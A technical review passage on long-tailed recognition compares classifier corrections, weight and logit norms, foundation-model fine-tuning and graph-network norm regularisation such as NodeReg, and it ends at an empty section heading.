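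Suppose the angles of tail features follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 degrees. With equal norms, the tail error is 40%. Making the tail vector 2.1 times as long as the head vector moves the boundary 20 degrees towards the head class and lowers the tail error to 11%. If the head features centre on their own vector with a standard deviation of 10 degrees, the new boundary misclassifies less than 1% of head images. A better boundary can therefore prevent many errors that began with poor features. The "classifier error" in the division above includes these errors, because it means any error that a new classifier can remove, whatever caused it.

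*Full Collapse Is Suboptimal* (2026) attributes many of the remaining tail errors to rare images that look like images of other classes, rather than to long-tailed bias. Its evidence is that the network processes the misclassified images much as it processes images of common classes, but imbalanced training could itself cause this. One of the paper's examples is a confusion between streetcars and dolphins, which hardly look alike, although the paper suggests that similar backgrounds may be responsible.

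### Many classifiers on the same features

Studies of classifier corrections often use different feature extractors, which makes their results hard to compare. Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Classifier Re-Training in Long-Tailed Recognition*, tested many of them on one set of frozen features, from the first stage of Alshammari and colleagues' weight balancing. These are some of the accuracies on CIFAR-100-LT at R = 100, in per cent:

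| Classifier | Many-shot | Medium-shot | Few-shot | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 78.74 | 47.37 | 14.33 | 48.44 |
| MaxNorm (cap on weight length) | 77.60 | 49.37 | 23.99 | 51.64 |
| Cosine (ignores all lengths) | 77.21 | 50.52 | 24.98 | 52.20 |
| Balanced softmax | 77.63 | 50.74 | 24.33 | 52.23 |
| Additive logit adjustment | 75.57 | 47.71 | 31.00 | 52.45 |
| τ-normalisation | 74.74 | 47.31 | 34.30 | 53.01 |
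| Class-balanced loss | 70.88 | 50.25 | 36.41 | 53.31 |

The corrections are based on different principles, but their overall accuracies are within two points of one another. They differ more in how much many-shot accuracy they give up for few-shot accuracy. Even the class-balanced loss, which does best on few-shot classes, leaves a 34-point gap between many-shot and few-shot accuracy.

Two other results should be read with caution. The four accuracies for re-sampling are identical to those of the original classifier, which suggests a copying error or a run that changed nothing. Learnable weight scaling gained only half a point, much less than Kang and colleagues gained with it on ImageNet-LT. They trained the scales on class-balanced samples, and without those, training does little to make the scales favour rare classes.

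### Is the weight norm a reliable measure?

Sun and colleagues object to judging classifiers by their weight norms. If you add the same vector δ to every weight vector, all the logits for an input change by the same amount, δ·h, so the probabilities stay the same even though the norms change. For example, adding (0, 3) to the weight vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1) gives (2, 3) and (0, 4). The first vector was twice as long as the second, but now it is shorter.

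Their conclusion that comparing norms between classes is meaningless is too strong for ordinary training. As the earlier two-class case showed, the updates from each training example sum to zero across the weight vectors. Gradient descent therefore never adds a common vector to all of them, and weight decay shrinks any common vector present at the start. Norms remain comparable within a network trained this way, but they don't by themselves determine which class the classifier favours.

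Their alternative is Logits Magnitude, which they define for each class as

L_k = (mean logit of the true class) − (mean logit of the other classes)

Despite its name, this is a difference between averages, not the length of a vector. The definition is ambiguous. It could compare class k's logit with the other logits on images of class k, or it could compare class k's logit on images of class k with the same logit on images of other classes, as the plots do. Adding δ to every weight vector never changes the first comparison but can change the second, so the version in the plots is open to the same objection as the weight norm.

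Averages can also hide errors. In the first invented example, the logits of classes A, B and C were 3, 1 and 2. If C is correct, its logit equals the average of the other two, so the difference is zero, but the margin is −1 because A's logit, the highest, is 1 above C's.

Sun and colleagues found that methods with more equal Logits Magnitudes across classes tended to be more accurate. They calculated the measure on test images, where a class with a clearly higher correct logit will naturally have fewer errors, so the correlation is weak evidence that balancing Logits Magnitude causes the improvement.

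Sun and colleagues also divided the standard deviation of each class's logits by its Logits Magnitude, which gives the scatter relative to the average separation. This ratio, which is more informative about the features, rose gradually from common to rare classes and was similar for all the classifiers they tested. Retraining the classifier evidently changes a rare class's average logit but has little effect on the relative scatter, as one would expect if the scatter comes from the features.

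They also propose retraining the classifier with label over-smoothing, which replaces the usual target probabilities of 1 and 0 with nearly equal ones. On CIFAR-100-LT, the target is 0.0298 for the correct class and 0.0098 for each of the other 99. The loss on an example is lowest when the correct logit exceeds every other logit by log(0.0298/0.0098), or about 1.1. Once examples of a common class reach that difference, increasing it further raises the loss.

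Label over-smoothing reached 54.9% accuracy on CIFAR-100-LT, compared with 53.4% for weight balancing. On ImageNet-LT, its accuracy was 54.4% overall, 63.2% on many-shot classes and 42.3% on few-shot classes. The remaining 21-point gap between many-shot and few-shot classes is much smaller than the original network's 58 points, but still substantial.

Retraining the classifier in the same way on different features lets us compare the features directly. On CIFAR-100-LT, retraining with label over-smoothing raised accuracy from 41.59% to 45.18% with features from cross-entropy training, and from 45.90% to 47.08% with features from balanced-softmax training. The 1.9-point difference that remained after retraining suggests that balanced softmax had improved the features as well as the classifier.

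*A Strong Balanced-Softmax Classifier-Retraining Baseline for Long-Tailed Recognition* (2026) sensibly concludes from this kind of comparison that if a method improves few-shot accuracy only by retraining the last layer on more balanced data, the gain should be credited to classifier retraining rather than to a more elaborate mechanism.

### Curvature as a rival explanation

Some classes are harder than others even when all have the same number of images. In *Curvature-Balanced Feature Manifold Learning for Long-Tailed Classification* (2023), Ma, Jiao and colleagues look for a property of the features that could explain this. They treat the features of each class as points near a curved surface. They fit a quadratic surface to the 40 nearest neighbours of each point, calculate the curvature there, and average the curvatures over the class.

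As VGG-16 and ResNet-18 networks trained on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, a class's accuracy depended less on how well its features were separated from those of other classes, and more strongly curved surfaces became more closely associated with lower accuracy. Each dataset has ten classes, so each correlation is calculated from only ten points.

Ma and colleagues then added a penalty to the loss, the sum over classes of log(G_k/G_min), where G_k is the average curvature of class k and G_min is the smallest of these averages. On ImageNet-LT, this raised a cross-entropy network's accuracy from 44.4% to 47.3%, and its few-shot accuracy from 7.7% to 19.5%. Kang and colleagues raised few-shot accuracy from the same starting point to 30.7% by rescaling only the classifier's weights, so flattening the features improved few-shot accuracy less than correcting the classifier did.

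The penalty also raised the accuracy of a ResNet-18 on the balanced CIFAR-100 from 75.6% to 77.1%, so curvature may be a general sign of difficult classes rather than an effect of imbalance. The measurement is doubtful for the rarest classes, since it fits 40 neighbours and a class may have only five training images. Still, the results show that accuracy can vary with the shape of a class's features, which the length of its weight vector doesn't capture.

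### Fine-tuning foundation models

A foundation model is a large network pretrained on broad data and then adapted, or fine-tuned, for particular tasks. A model like CLIP may already have useful features for a class that is rare in the fine-tuning data. Most of the remaining errors may therefore come from the classifier, depending on how much of the model changes during fine-tuning.

*Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* compares several ways of adapting CLIP to ImageNet-LT. The zero-shot version matches images to written class descriptions without fine-tuning. The lightweight version trains a classifier and small added modules but keeps the original weights fixed. Accuracies are in per cent.

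| What training changes | Head | Medium | Tail | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (zero-shot) | 69.2 | 67.6 | 67.7 | 68.3 |
| Classifier only | 77.6 | 73.7 | 68.0 | 74.4 |
| The whole model | 82.2 | 73.9 | 53.8 | 74.4 |
| Small added modules and the classifier | 81.3 | 77.4 | 73.4 | 78.3 |

Fine-tuning the whole model gives the best head accuracy but lowers tail accuracy by 14 points compared with training only the classifier. This happens even with a logit-adjusted loss. The likely cause is the mismatch between training and test features mentioned earlier. Kim and Kim found a similar mismatch in a much smaller network. Fine-tuning a small, arbitrary subset of the original weights gave a tail accuracy of 72.2%, so the number of weights that change seems to matter more than which ones.

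With lightweight fine-tuning, the classifier can still be strongly biased. Shi and colleagues used a cosine classifier, in which weight norms have no effect, and compared tail accuracy under two losses:

| Dataset | Cross-entropy (%) | Logit-adjusted loss (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-LT | 43.3 | 73.4 |
| Places-LT | 24.8 | 51.7 |
| iNaturalist 2018 | 71.2 | 82.3 |

Unequal norms can't explain the low accuracies in the cross-entropy column. The network can still favour common classes through the directions of its weight vectors and features.

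The two losses also train different features, so this comparison doesn't show whether the gain comes from the features or the classifier. Chen, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Bias of Foundation Model under Long-tailed Distribution*, tested the features of similar CLIP models with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which has no weight vectors and classifies an image using the labels of the most similar features. On the tail classes of ImageNet-LT, this classifier was 66.14% accurate with features from cross-entropy training and 66.43% with features from logit-adjusted training. On Places-LT, the figures were 47.92% and 48.75%. The features were almost equally good, so most of the large gain on tail classes probably comes from the classifier.

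Norms do affect accuracy on one dataset, iNaturalist. Shi and colleagues also trained an ordinary linear classifier with the logit-adjusted loss and compared it with one that divides each weight vector by its length. On ImageNet-LT and Places-LT, the overall accuracies differed by at most 0.1 points. On iNaturalist, where the linear classifier's norms were much more uneven, normalisation raised overall accuracy from 76.7% to 80.1% and tail accuracy from 75.8% to 81.7%. Menon and colleagues had found that full normalisation made an already trained network worse on iNaturalist, but Shi and colleagues normalised during training, so the directions of the weights and the features could adapt.

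### Problems inherited from pretraining

Foundation models also learn from imbalanced data. Because CLIP's pretraining data isn't public, Chen and colleagues used the model's zero-shot predictions to estimate which classes were rare in it. After fine-tuning on Places-LT, accuracy was lowest for classes that were rare in both pretraining and fine-tuning. The logit-adjusted loss largely corrected for rarity in the fine-tuning data, but not for rarity in the pretraining data.

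Chen and colleagues then included the estimated pretraining frequencies in the loss. Overall accuracy on ImageNet-LT was 77.10%, compared with 77.12% when they adjusted for the fine-tuning frequencies alone, and tail accuracy was 1.3 points lower. They argue that a model with little pretraining on a class may recognise only some of its visual features, such as a dog's head but not its body. Changing the logits can't supply the missing information.

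Their own method combines three models pretrained on different data. It raised tail accuracy on ImageNet-LT from 72.64% for the best single model to 74.99%. Head accuracy also rose by almost two points, and combining models often improves accuracy anyway, so the gain is only weak evidence that the method corrects an inherited imbalance.

Pretrained features can be a poor fit for specialised images. *SciLT* (Chen and Su, 2026) compares a fine-tuned CLIP with a ResNet-18 trained from scratch on three medical datasets, using the logit-adjusted loss for both. Average per-class accuracy rose from 65.9% to 72.4% on skin images and from 95.8% to 98.2% on blood cells, but fell from 24.6% to 20.8% on chest X-rays.

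On the X-rays, fine-tuned CLIP classified none of the few-shot test images correctly with cross-entropy and 11.33% with the logit-adjusted loss. Few-shot accuracy rose to 14.24% when Chen and Su used features from the second-to-last layer instead of the last. The final layer had apparently lost some information useful for rare classes. But the average accuracy per class fell slightly, from 20.8% to 20.2%, so the earlier features weren't better for every class.

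A corrected classifier can still misclassify every image of a rare class when the training images are also unrepresentative. *Benchmarking NACTI Species Recognition in Long-Tailed Regimes* (2026) describes tests on wildlife photographs in which horses and wild turkeys looked very different in the training and test sets. Even the best model, with the strongest long-tail corrections, misclassified every horse in the test set, usually as a common species. The paper attributes the errors to both class imbalance and the change in appearance, but the test can't separate their effects.

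## How does a graph change the norms of rare-class nodes?

In an image classifier, a photograph's feature vector depends only on the photograph and the network's weights. A graph neural network also mixes in the features of a node's neighbours, so a node's vector can be short because of its place in the graph, even if the weights are not biased towards any class.

The usual task is to classify every node when only a few have labels. Cora, for example, contains 2,708 documents in seven classes, linked by citations. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) gave their model the words and links of every document but only 20 labels per class, covering about 5% of the documents. When the labels are also imbalanced, performance on rare classes can be very poor. *On the Safety of Graph Representation Learning* (2026) found that, at an imbalance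 ratio of 10, methods that used only the links identified almost none of the rare-class nodes on Cora and CiteSeer, another citation network, but did much better on common classes.

### One layer of a graph convolutional network

Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN) first links each node to itself, so that the node keeps part of its own feature. If x_j is the current vector of node j, one layer computes

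h_i = σ(W Σ_j x_j / √(d_i d_j))

The sum runs over node i and its neighbours. The degree d_i is the number of links at node i, including the added one. W is a trained weight matrix, and σ is usually a ReLU. In the last layer, W holds the class weight vectors and softmax replaces σ. The network has two layers, so each prediction depends on nodes up to two links away.

Mixing the vectors before or after multiplying by W gives the same logits. We can therefore treat the mixed vector Σ_j x_j / √(d_i d_j) as the feature in the last layer, and "node vector" below means this mixed vector. Because the formula has no biases, changing only the length of a node vector does not change the predicted class.

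Kipf and Welling trained their GCN with Adam, which can give rare classes longer weight vectors than common classes in image classifiers. The gradient argument that rare classes get shorter weight vectors therefore doesn't necessarily apply to a GCN.

### Mixed neighbourhoods

Suppose a node takes a plain average of its neighbours' vectors, each of length 1. If a share s of them point in the direction of the node's own class and the rest point in one perpendicular direction, the average has length √(s² + (1 − s)²), which is less than 1 when s is strictly between 0 and 1.

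| Share from own class | Length of average | Angle from own class's direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0° |
| 0.9 | 0.91 | 6° |
| 0.7 | 0.76 | 23° |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 45° |
| 0.3 | 0.76 | 67° |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 84° |

As more of a node's neighbours come from the other class, its vector gets shorter and turns away from its own class, until the neighbourhood is evenly split. After that the vector gets longer again, but it points towards the wrong class. Length therefore shows how much the neighbours agree, not whether they belong to the right class. The vector also shortens less when the two classes have similar directions. If the cosine between them is 0.8, an even split still leaves a length of 0.95.

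Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) prove the general rule in *Normalize Then Propagate* that if all the vectors start with length 1, the mixed vector is at most as long as the sum of the weights, and reaches that length only if all the vectors point in the same direction. They divide the mixed vector's length by this maximum to measure agreement, and use the result as an extra training signal for unlabelled nodes.

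Differences between vectors of the same class also shorten their average, especially for nodes with many neighbours. If unit vectors scatter independently around a mean of length 0.8, the root-mean-square length of their average is 1 for one neighbour, 0.85 for four and 0.81 for sixteen. With plain averaging, having few neighbours can therefore make a node's vector longer.

### Do rare classes have more mixed neighbourhoods?

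Measurements on real graphs suggest that rare-class nodes often have neighbours from other classes. In *Tackling the Imbalance for GNNs*, Rui Wang and colleagues (2021) calculated an index of how much the classes of a node's neighbours differ from its own. With two classes, the index is 1 − s. On five graphs, rarer classes tended to have a higher index and lower accuracy, but with exceptions. One class in the Flickr graph had low accuracy despite a low index, which Wang and colleagues attribute mainly to the training loss favouring common classes.

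Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Class-Imbalanced Graph Learning without Class Rebalancing*, compared two of the three classes in PubMed, a citation network. The average ratio of other-class to same-class neighbours was 1.36 for the minority class and 0.18 for the majority class. Nodes with exactly these ratios would have 42% and 85% of their neighbours in their own class. In the perpendicular example, their vectors would have lengths of 0.72 and 0.86, though these lengths are calculated from the ratios, not measured. The average ratios may not describe typical nodes, because Liu and colleagues found that the harm was concentrated in a small fraction of minority nodes with very mixed neighbourhoods.

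A class can also be rare among the labels without being rare in the graph. Many experiments create imbalance by hiding labels. For instance, *GraphSB* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) keeps 20 labels for some classes of a citation network and fewer for the others. Hiding labels doesn't change any node's neighbours or degree, so a mixed neighbourhood can explain the errors it adds only by interacting with training.

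### What degree adds

Wang and colleagues analyse a random graph with two classes. The minority class has m nodes and the majority class has R times as many. Two nodes share a link with probability p if they belong to the same class and q if they don't. The expected degrees are

minority: m(p + qR)

majority: m(q + pR)

The paper defines its symbol for m as the size of the majority class, but the formulas only work if that symbol is the size of the minority class. In the paper's example, p = 0.5, q = 0.1 and R = 10, so a majority node has 3.4 times as many neighbours as a minority node. Only a third of a minority node's neighbours belong to its own class, compared with 98% for a majority node.

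The next table gives the lengths of the average node vectors in this example, if the two classes start with perpendicular vectors of length 1. It uses expected degrees and leaves out the links from nodes to themselves.

| How the layer combines neighbours | Minority length | Majority length | Minority ÷ majority | Minority vector's angle from its own class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1.12m | 5.00m | 0.22 | 63° |
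| Plain average | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 63° |
| GCN weighting | 0.49 | 0.98 | 0.50 | 47° |

The minority vector is shorter in every row, but how much shorter depends on the layer's design. Under GCN weighting, a node's weights don't add up to 1. *RawlsGCN* (2022) found that their total rises with degree, and here it is 0.69 for a minority node and 1.02 for a majority node. This difference alone would make the minority vector 0.68 times as long as the majority vector. The more mixed neighbourhood shortens it by a further factor of 0.73, which gives the ratio of 0.50. GCN weighting also changes the minority vector's direction less than plain averaging does, because it gives less weight to neighbours with many links, which are mostly majority nodes.

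Later layers can remove these differences. *CKGConv* (2024) proves that sums and plain averages become identical after LayerNorm, which standardises each node's vector separately. LayerNorm also gives all the vectors the same length, before any learned rescaling.

Wang and colleagues claim that the distance between the two class means shrinks exponentially as a GCN gets deeper, by a factor of 0.31 per layer in the example. If we ignore the trained weights and the ReLU, this is true of plain averaging, where both means approach the same vector. Under GCN weighting, the means approach the same direction, but the minority mean's length approaches 0.54 times the majority mean's, so a difference in length remains at any depth. Their proof doesn't show this difference because it replaces the square roots in the GCN weights with a crude approximation.

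The random graph links class size to degree because it assumes the same p for both classes. In a real graph, a small class could be tightly connected, so its nodes would have high degrees. *LTE4G* (2022) therefore sorts nodes by class size and degree separately, which gives four groups, including rare-class nodes with more than five neighbours. The term "long-tailed" can obscure this distinction, because *ResNorm* (2022) uses it for a graph where a few nodes have many neighbours and most have few, whatever their classes.

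Rare-class nodes plausibly have shorter vectors in an ordinary GCN, and a method called NodeReg is designed to even out node norms. But the evidence so far consists of measured neighbourhoods and calculated vector lengths, which is weaker than measuring the vectors themselves for each class.

### Do short node vectors cause errors?

Subramonian, Kang and Sun (2024), in *Theoretical and Empirical Insights into the Origins of Degree Bias*, studied why graph networks often do worse on nodes with few neighbours. They define the lead of the correct class as its logit minus that of a particular rival. If the average lead is positive, the probability that the rival wins is at most

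1/(1 + Q), where Q = (average lead)² / (variance of the lead)

With an average lead of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, the limit is 20%. Halving the node vector halves both numbers, so the limit stays at 20%. Halving only the average lead raises the limit to 50%.

In their simplified linear networks, GCN weighting makes a node's vector roughly proportional to the square root of its degree. Low-degree nodes therefore lie closer to the decision boundary, but their vectors also vary less. Under plain averaging, nodes with similar neighbourhoods have similar average vectors whatever their degree, but the vectors of low-degree nodes vary more. In both cases, having fewer neighbours to average out the noise raises the upper bound on the error probability.

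In the random graph, this effect combines with mixing. If m = 10, minority nodes have about 15 neighbours and majority nodes have about 51, each with independent noise of the same size. Plain averaging reduces the distance between the class means to 31% of its original value and divides the noise by 3.9 for minority nodes and 7.1 for majority nodes. Relative to the noise, the distance grows by a factor of 1.2 for minority nodes and 2.2 for majority nodes. The graph helps both classes in this example, but it helps the minority much less, and this difference is unrelated to the length of the vectors.

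Subramonian and colleagues tested their theory on eight real networks. Low-degree nodes generally had higher test loss, except in two networks where links often connect nodes of different classes. Under GCN weighting, smaller logit norms alone could explain some of the higher loss.

Short vectors can matter more during training. Subramonian and colleagues prove that, with GCN weighting and other things equal, the most a node's loss can change in one step is proportional to the square root of its degree. On CiteSeer with GCN weighting, the training loss fell more slowly for low-degree nodes than for high-degree ones. With plain averaging, the two curves overlapped for about the first 20 epochs. Networks of both kinds could reach their maximum training accuracy with enough training, so slow learning matters most when training is short.

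*A Comprehensive Benchmark on Spectral GNNs* (2024) tested the weighting more directly. It gave neighbour j the weight d_i^(a−1) d_j^(−a), where a = 0 is a plain average and a = 0.5 is GCN weighting. Increasing a widened the accuracy advantage of high-degree nodes, though less consistently where neighbours often belong to different classes. A larger a makes the vectors of high-degree nodes relatively longer, but it also reweights the neighbours, which changes the vectors' directions. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of length.

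### The number, position and reach of labels

Labels can be unbalanced in their number, their position or their reach, and none of these is the same as an imbalance in norms.

The number of labels determines how much each class counts in the loss, as it does for images.

The position of the labels matters because a label near the border between two classes also influences nodes on the other side. *Topology-Imbalance Learning for Semi-Supervised Node Classification* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with label propagation, which spreads labels along links. Choosing labelled nodes uniformly at random gave the large class more labels, and the boundary moved into the small class. Labelling equal numbers from both classes reversed this bias, because more of the small class's labels lay near the border and the boundary moved into the large class.

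ReNode measures a labelled node's position by starting random walks there and adding up the influence of other classes' labels at the nodes the walks visit. A high total, or conflict, suggests that the node is near a border between classes. Across 50 random training sets, overall conflict had a correlation of −0.618 with GCN performance. ReNode therefore gives labels with less conflict more weight in the loss. This raised a GCN's F1 score (which combines precision and recall) from 79.1 to 79.8 on Cora and from 74.6 to 76.1 on PubMed. On Cora training sets with high conflict, the score rose from 76.5 to 78.7. Position affects performance, but correcting for it this way brings only modest gains.

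The reach of a label is the number of nodes it can influence. Zhang and colleagues calculate that in a two-layer network, the standard labels reach 61.4% of nodes on Cora and 32.8% on CiteSeer, or about 12 and 9 nodes per label. A label on a node with many neighbours usually reaches more nodes, so classes with equal numbers of labels can reach different numbers of nodes. On PubMed, Liu and colleagues found that the only nearby labels were from other classes for 4% of minority nodes and 0.4% of majority nodes.

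Sun, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Position-aware Structure Learning for Graph Topology-imbalance*, measure how close nodes are to labeled nodes of their own class and consider whether the path between them is a bottleneck, where information from many other nodes weakens the label's influence. On an artificial graph of 3,000 nodes, choosing different nodes to label changed a GCN's accuracy by up to 15.4%. Keeping the labels but changing the links changed it by up to 26.3%. Accuracy was higher when labels were closer and paths less congested, but the two varied together, so the experiments don't separate their effects.

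### Ambiguous directions

Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Geometric Imbalance in Semi-Supervised Node Classification*, explain errors on rare classes by the directions of unlabelled nodes' vectors. They rescale every vector to length 1, so their account doesn't depend on norms at all. For a node u of class y, they define the score

G(u) = ‖h_u − μ_y‖² / Σ ‖μ_a − μ_b‖²

Here h_u is the node vector rescaled to length 1, the μ are the class centres, also of length 1, and the sum runs over pairs of different classes. The squared distance between two unit vectors is 2 − 2 cos θ, so the score depends only on angles. If there are two centres at right angles and the pair is counted once, a node 10 degrees from its own centre, towards the other, scores 0.015. The score rises to 0.29 at 45 degrees and 1 at 90 degrees.

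Yan and colleagues interpret a high score as ambiguity, but the node at 90 degrees lies exactly on the wrong centre, so its position is wrong rather than ambiguous. The filter they use in practice fits the idea of ambiguity better, because it discards a node if its distances to the two nearest centres are almost equal.

They also state a theorem that the average score of minority nodes rises with the imbalance ratio when the feature extractor and class centres are fixed. Under those conditions, a node's score can change only if its inputs or neighbours change. In several benchmarks they only hide labels, which changes neither, so any increase in score there must come from training.

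Yan and colleagues' comparison on Cora suggests that mixing contributes. After training on imbalanced labels, rare-class nodes became more scattered in a graph network but stayed in compact clusters in an ordinary network that ignored the links. The comparison relies only on t-SNE plots, but they also found that higher scores were associated with less certain predictions.

Their method, UNREAL, adds unlabelled nodes to the training set when a clustering algorithm and the classifier agree on their class, and it can also filter out ambiguous nodes. On Cora with an imbalance ratio of 10, it raised a GCN's balanced accuracy from 62.8% to 78.3%, while the best competing method reached 72.2%. The extra training labels could account for much of this gain, so the result doesn't show how many errors came from ambiguous directions.

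## Does equalising norms improve node classification?

Yang, Xia and colleagues (2025) give the most direct version of the norm explanation for graphs in *NodeReg*. They say that rare-class nodes get representations with small norms, that this blurs the boundary between rare and common classes, and that a penalty that equalises the norms corrects the problem. The penalty improved classification in their tests, but it is much less certain that it did so by equalising the norms.

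They use "representation" to mean a node's vector of logits, so their norm is the logit norm, not the length of the mixed feature vector that the last layer receives.

### One labelled node

When a GCN was trained on Cora with a single labelled node in one class, the training vectors of that class were much shorter than the rest. In a plot of the test nodes' vectors, the nodes formed a star, and the rare class overlapped with common classes near the star's centre. When the GCN was trained with the penalty, the test nodes formed a ring and the rare class stayed separate.

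The paper doesn't report the norms as numbers, so the size of the gap is unknown. Cora has seven classes, and a two-dimensional plot of seven-entry vectors may not preserve their lengths. A single labelled node is also a very small sample. If it had few links, GCN weighting could have shortened its vector regardless of its class. Repeating the experiment with other nodes and classes would have addressed this.

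The plots are also consistent with reverse causation. A network that can't decide between classes gives a node nearly equal logits, and if these average about zero, the logit vector is short. Rare-class test nodes would then gather near the centre because the network is unsure about them.

A ring does not by itself mean better classification. The length of a logit vector never changes the predicted class, so stretching every vector in the star to the same length would produce a ring with the same errors. The penalty can improve predictions only by changing what the network learns.

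### How the penalty works

NodeReg first computes the mean norm over all nodes, labelled or not:

F̄ = (1/|V|) Σ_v ‖z_v‖

Here z_v is the logit vector of node v, and |V| is the number of nodes. The optimiser treats F̄ as a constant, so it can't reduce the penalty by changing the mean directly. The next step is to calculate each node's relative deviation from the mean:

δ_v = 1 − ‖z_v‖/F̄

This is positive for short vectors and negative for long ones. The penalty for the node is a smooth L1 function, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out:

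δ_v²/(2γ) if |δ_v| < γ, and |δ_v| − γ/2 otherwise

The setting γ determines where the curve changes. NodeReg adds the average penalty over all nodes to the cross-entropy loss.

Suppose three nodes have logit vectors of length 2, 4 and 6. The mean is 4 and the deviations are 0.5, 0 and −0.5. With γ = 0.0001, the penalties are almost exactly 0.5, 0 and 0.5. The penalty pushes the first node's vector to lengthen and the third node's vector to shorten, with equal strength. A node of length 3.9 would get the same push as a node of length 2, because the linear part of the penalty has a constant slope.

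The penalty depends only on the relative lengths of the logit vectors. Doubling every logit in the graph leaves it unchanged, so it doesn't stop the network from becoming more confident overall. It also doesn't force a node to favour any class. With seven classes, a logit vector whose entries are all 1.51 has a length of about 4 and gives every class the same probability.

### Results

For the main test, Yang and colleagues used 20 labelled nodes in each majority class and 2 in each minority class. They call this an imbalance ratio of 0.1, which is R = 10 in the usual definition. The minority classes were three of seven in Cora, three of six in CiteSeer, one of three in PubMed, and five of ten in each of two other networks: the product network Amazon-Computers and part of the citation network ogbn-arxiv.

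In these tests, NodeReg was added to BIM (Balanced Influence Maximization) rather than to a plain GCN, so the fair comparison is with BIM alone. BIM, a 2024 method by Wentao Zhang and colleagues, addresses differences in how many nodes each label can influence as well as differences in the number of labels. The table gives F1 scores for BIM with and without NodeReg, averaged equally over classes, in per cent, with the standard deviation over five runs.

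| Dataset | Plain GCN | BIM | BIM with NodeReg | Gain over BIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 52.9 | 68.9 ± 2.2 | 71.3 ± 0.2 | 2.4 |
| CiteSeer | 21.7 | 48.7 ± 7.1 | 61.3 ± 0.6 | 12.6 |
| PubMed | 51.8 | 78.6 ± 0.6 | 79.7 ± 0.7 | 1.1 |
| ogbn-arxiv | 30.1 | 45.6 ± 1.9 | 54.4 ± 0.3 | 8.8 |
| Amazon-Computers | 73.9 | 78.9 ± 1.3 | 80.8 ± 0.6 | 1.9 |

The paper's abstract lists these gains as 1.4% to 25.9%, which are percentages of BIM's score, not points. On Cora, BIM accounts for 16 of the 18.4 points that the combined method gains over the plain GCN. On CiteSeer and ogbn-arxiv, NodeReg contributes a much larger share of the gain, and the differences are too large to be chance variation between runs.

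NodeReg also made the results far more consistent on several datasets. BIM's score on CiteSeer varied a lot from run to run, so part of the 12.6-point gain may come from avoiding bad runs.

When Yang and colleagues varied the imbalance on Cora, the gain shrank as the labels became more balanced, from 2.4 points with 2 labels per minority class to 1.1 with 6, 0.4 with 10 and 0.3 with 14. The norm explanation predicts this pattern, but almost any correction for imbalance would produce it too, since more balanced labels leave less to correct.

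The reported node classification scores are averages over classes, with no separate scores for rare classes. The average could therefore rise because of improvements on rare classes, common classes, or both.

### Another penalty on the same norms

If equal norms improve classification, other ways of equalising them should help too. The closest alternative is L_bound, from an earlier paper with the same first author, *Bounded and Uniform Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection for Graphs* (Yang, Liang and colleagues, 2024). The paper aims to detect nodes unlike anything in the training data. A node's score is the logarithm of Σ exp(z_k), and scores spread between neighbouring nodes, so one extreme value can distort nearby scores. L_bound limits extreme values by penalising the variance of the logit norms divided by their mean. A second penalty evens out the sums of the logits, because adding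 a constant to all of a node's logits changes the score but not the class probabilities. NodeReg has no equivalent of the second penalty.

Yang and colleagues added L_bound to BIM, and also tried two losses that act on directions as well as, or instead of, lengths.

| Method | Cora F1 | CiteSeer F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BIM | 68.9 | 48.7 |
| BIM with supervised contrastive loss | 58.5 | 39.0 |
| BIM with centre loss | 62.4 | 41.5 |
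| BIM with L_bound | 48.1 | 35.4 |
| BIM with NodeReg | 71.3 | 61.3 |

Supervised contrastive loss pulls nodes of the same class together and pushes other classes away, while centre loss pulls each node towards its class centre. Neither is a good test of the effect of norms. Yang and colleagues define the contrastive loss using cosine similarity, which doesn't depend on the norm.

L_bound is a much better test. In the plots, it evened out the norms fairly well, leaving the rare class with only slightly shorter vectors than NodeReg did, yet it lowered F1 by 20.8 points on Cora and 13.3 on CiteSeer. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that more equal norms are enough to improve classification.

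Yang and colleagues blame unstable optimisation. L_bound's slope grows with the deviation, whereas the slope of NodeReg's penalty has a fixed upper limit. They suggest that imbalanced data makes the instability worse, and note that the 2024 method trains for dozens of epochs before switching L_bound on.

This argument has some merit, but their derivation contains a mistake. L_bound equals the average of δ² multiplied by F̄, but they divide by F̄ instead. For lengths of 2, 4 and 6, the variance is 2.67 and the mean is 4, so L_bound is 0.67, whereas their version gives 0.04.

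The difference affects how strongly the two penalties act. Before dividing by the number of nodes, L_bound pulls on a node's length with strength 2|δ|, while NodeReg pulls with strength 1/F̄ outside the quadratic zone. For a node half as long as average, L_bound's strength is 1, while NodeReg's is 0.25 if the mean length is 4 and 0.1 if it is 10. With equal weights in the loss, L_bound is therefore a much stronger penalty when logits are large. It might have failed only because it overwhelmed the cross-entropy loss, in which case a smaller weight would fix it. Yang and colleagues report no results for L_bound at different strengths.

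Short vectors also can't cause the unlimited slope, because their δ is always below 1, so the pull on them never exceeds 2. Only vectors far longer than average can get a very large pull.

The results for γ also fit the stability argument poorly. NodeReg worked best on imbalanced data with γ below 0.0001, and larger values lowered performance. The gradient with respect to δ goes from −1 to 1 as δ goes from −γ to γ, so a tiny γ makes the change very sharp. Yang and colleagues suggest the opposite, that a larger γ makes it sharper. If smooth optimisation were the main advantage, a larger γ should have helped.

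L_bound doesn't always interfere with training. In other tests, Yang and colleagues made the node features differ between training and test nodes, and added the penalties to CaNet, a method designed for such differences. L_bound raised accuracy from 96.1% to 97.8% on Cora and from 94.6% to 96.0% on CiteSeer, while NodeReg reached 98.6% and 97.5%. So the harm in the earlier tests could come from the class imbalance, as they propose, or from some interaction with BIM. Training curves for L_bound on a plain GCN, with both balanced and imbalanced labels, would help distinguish these explanations.

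### What else could explain the gain?

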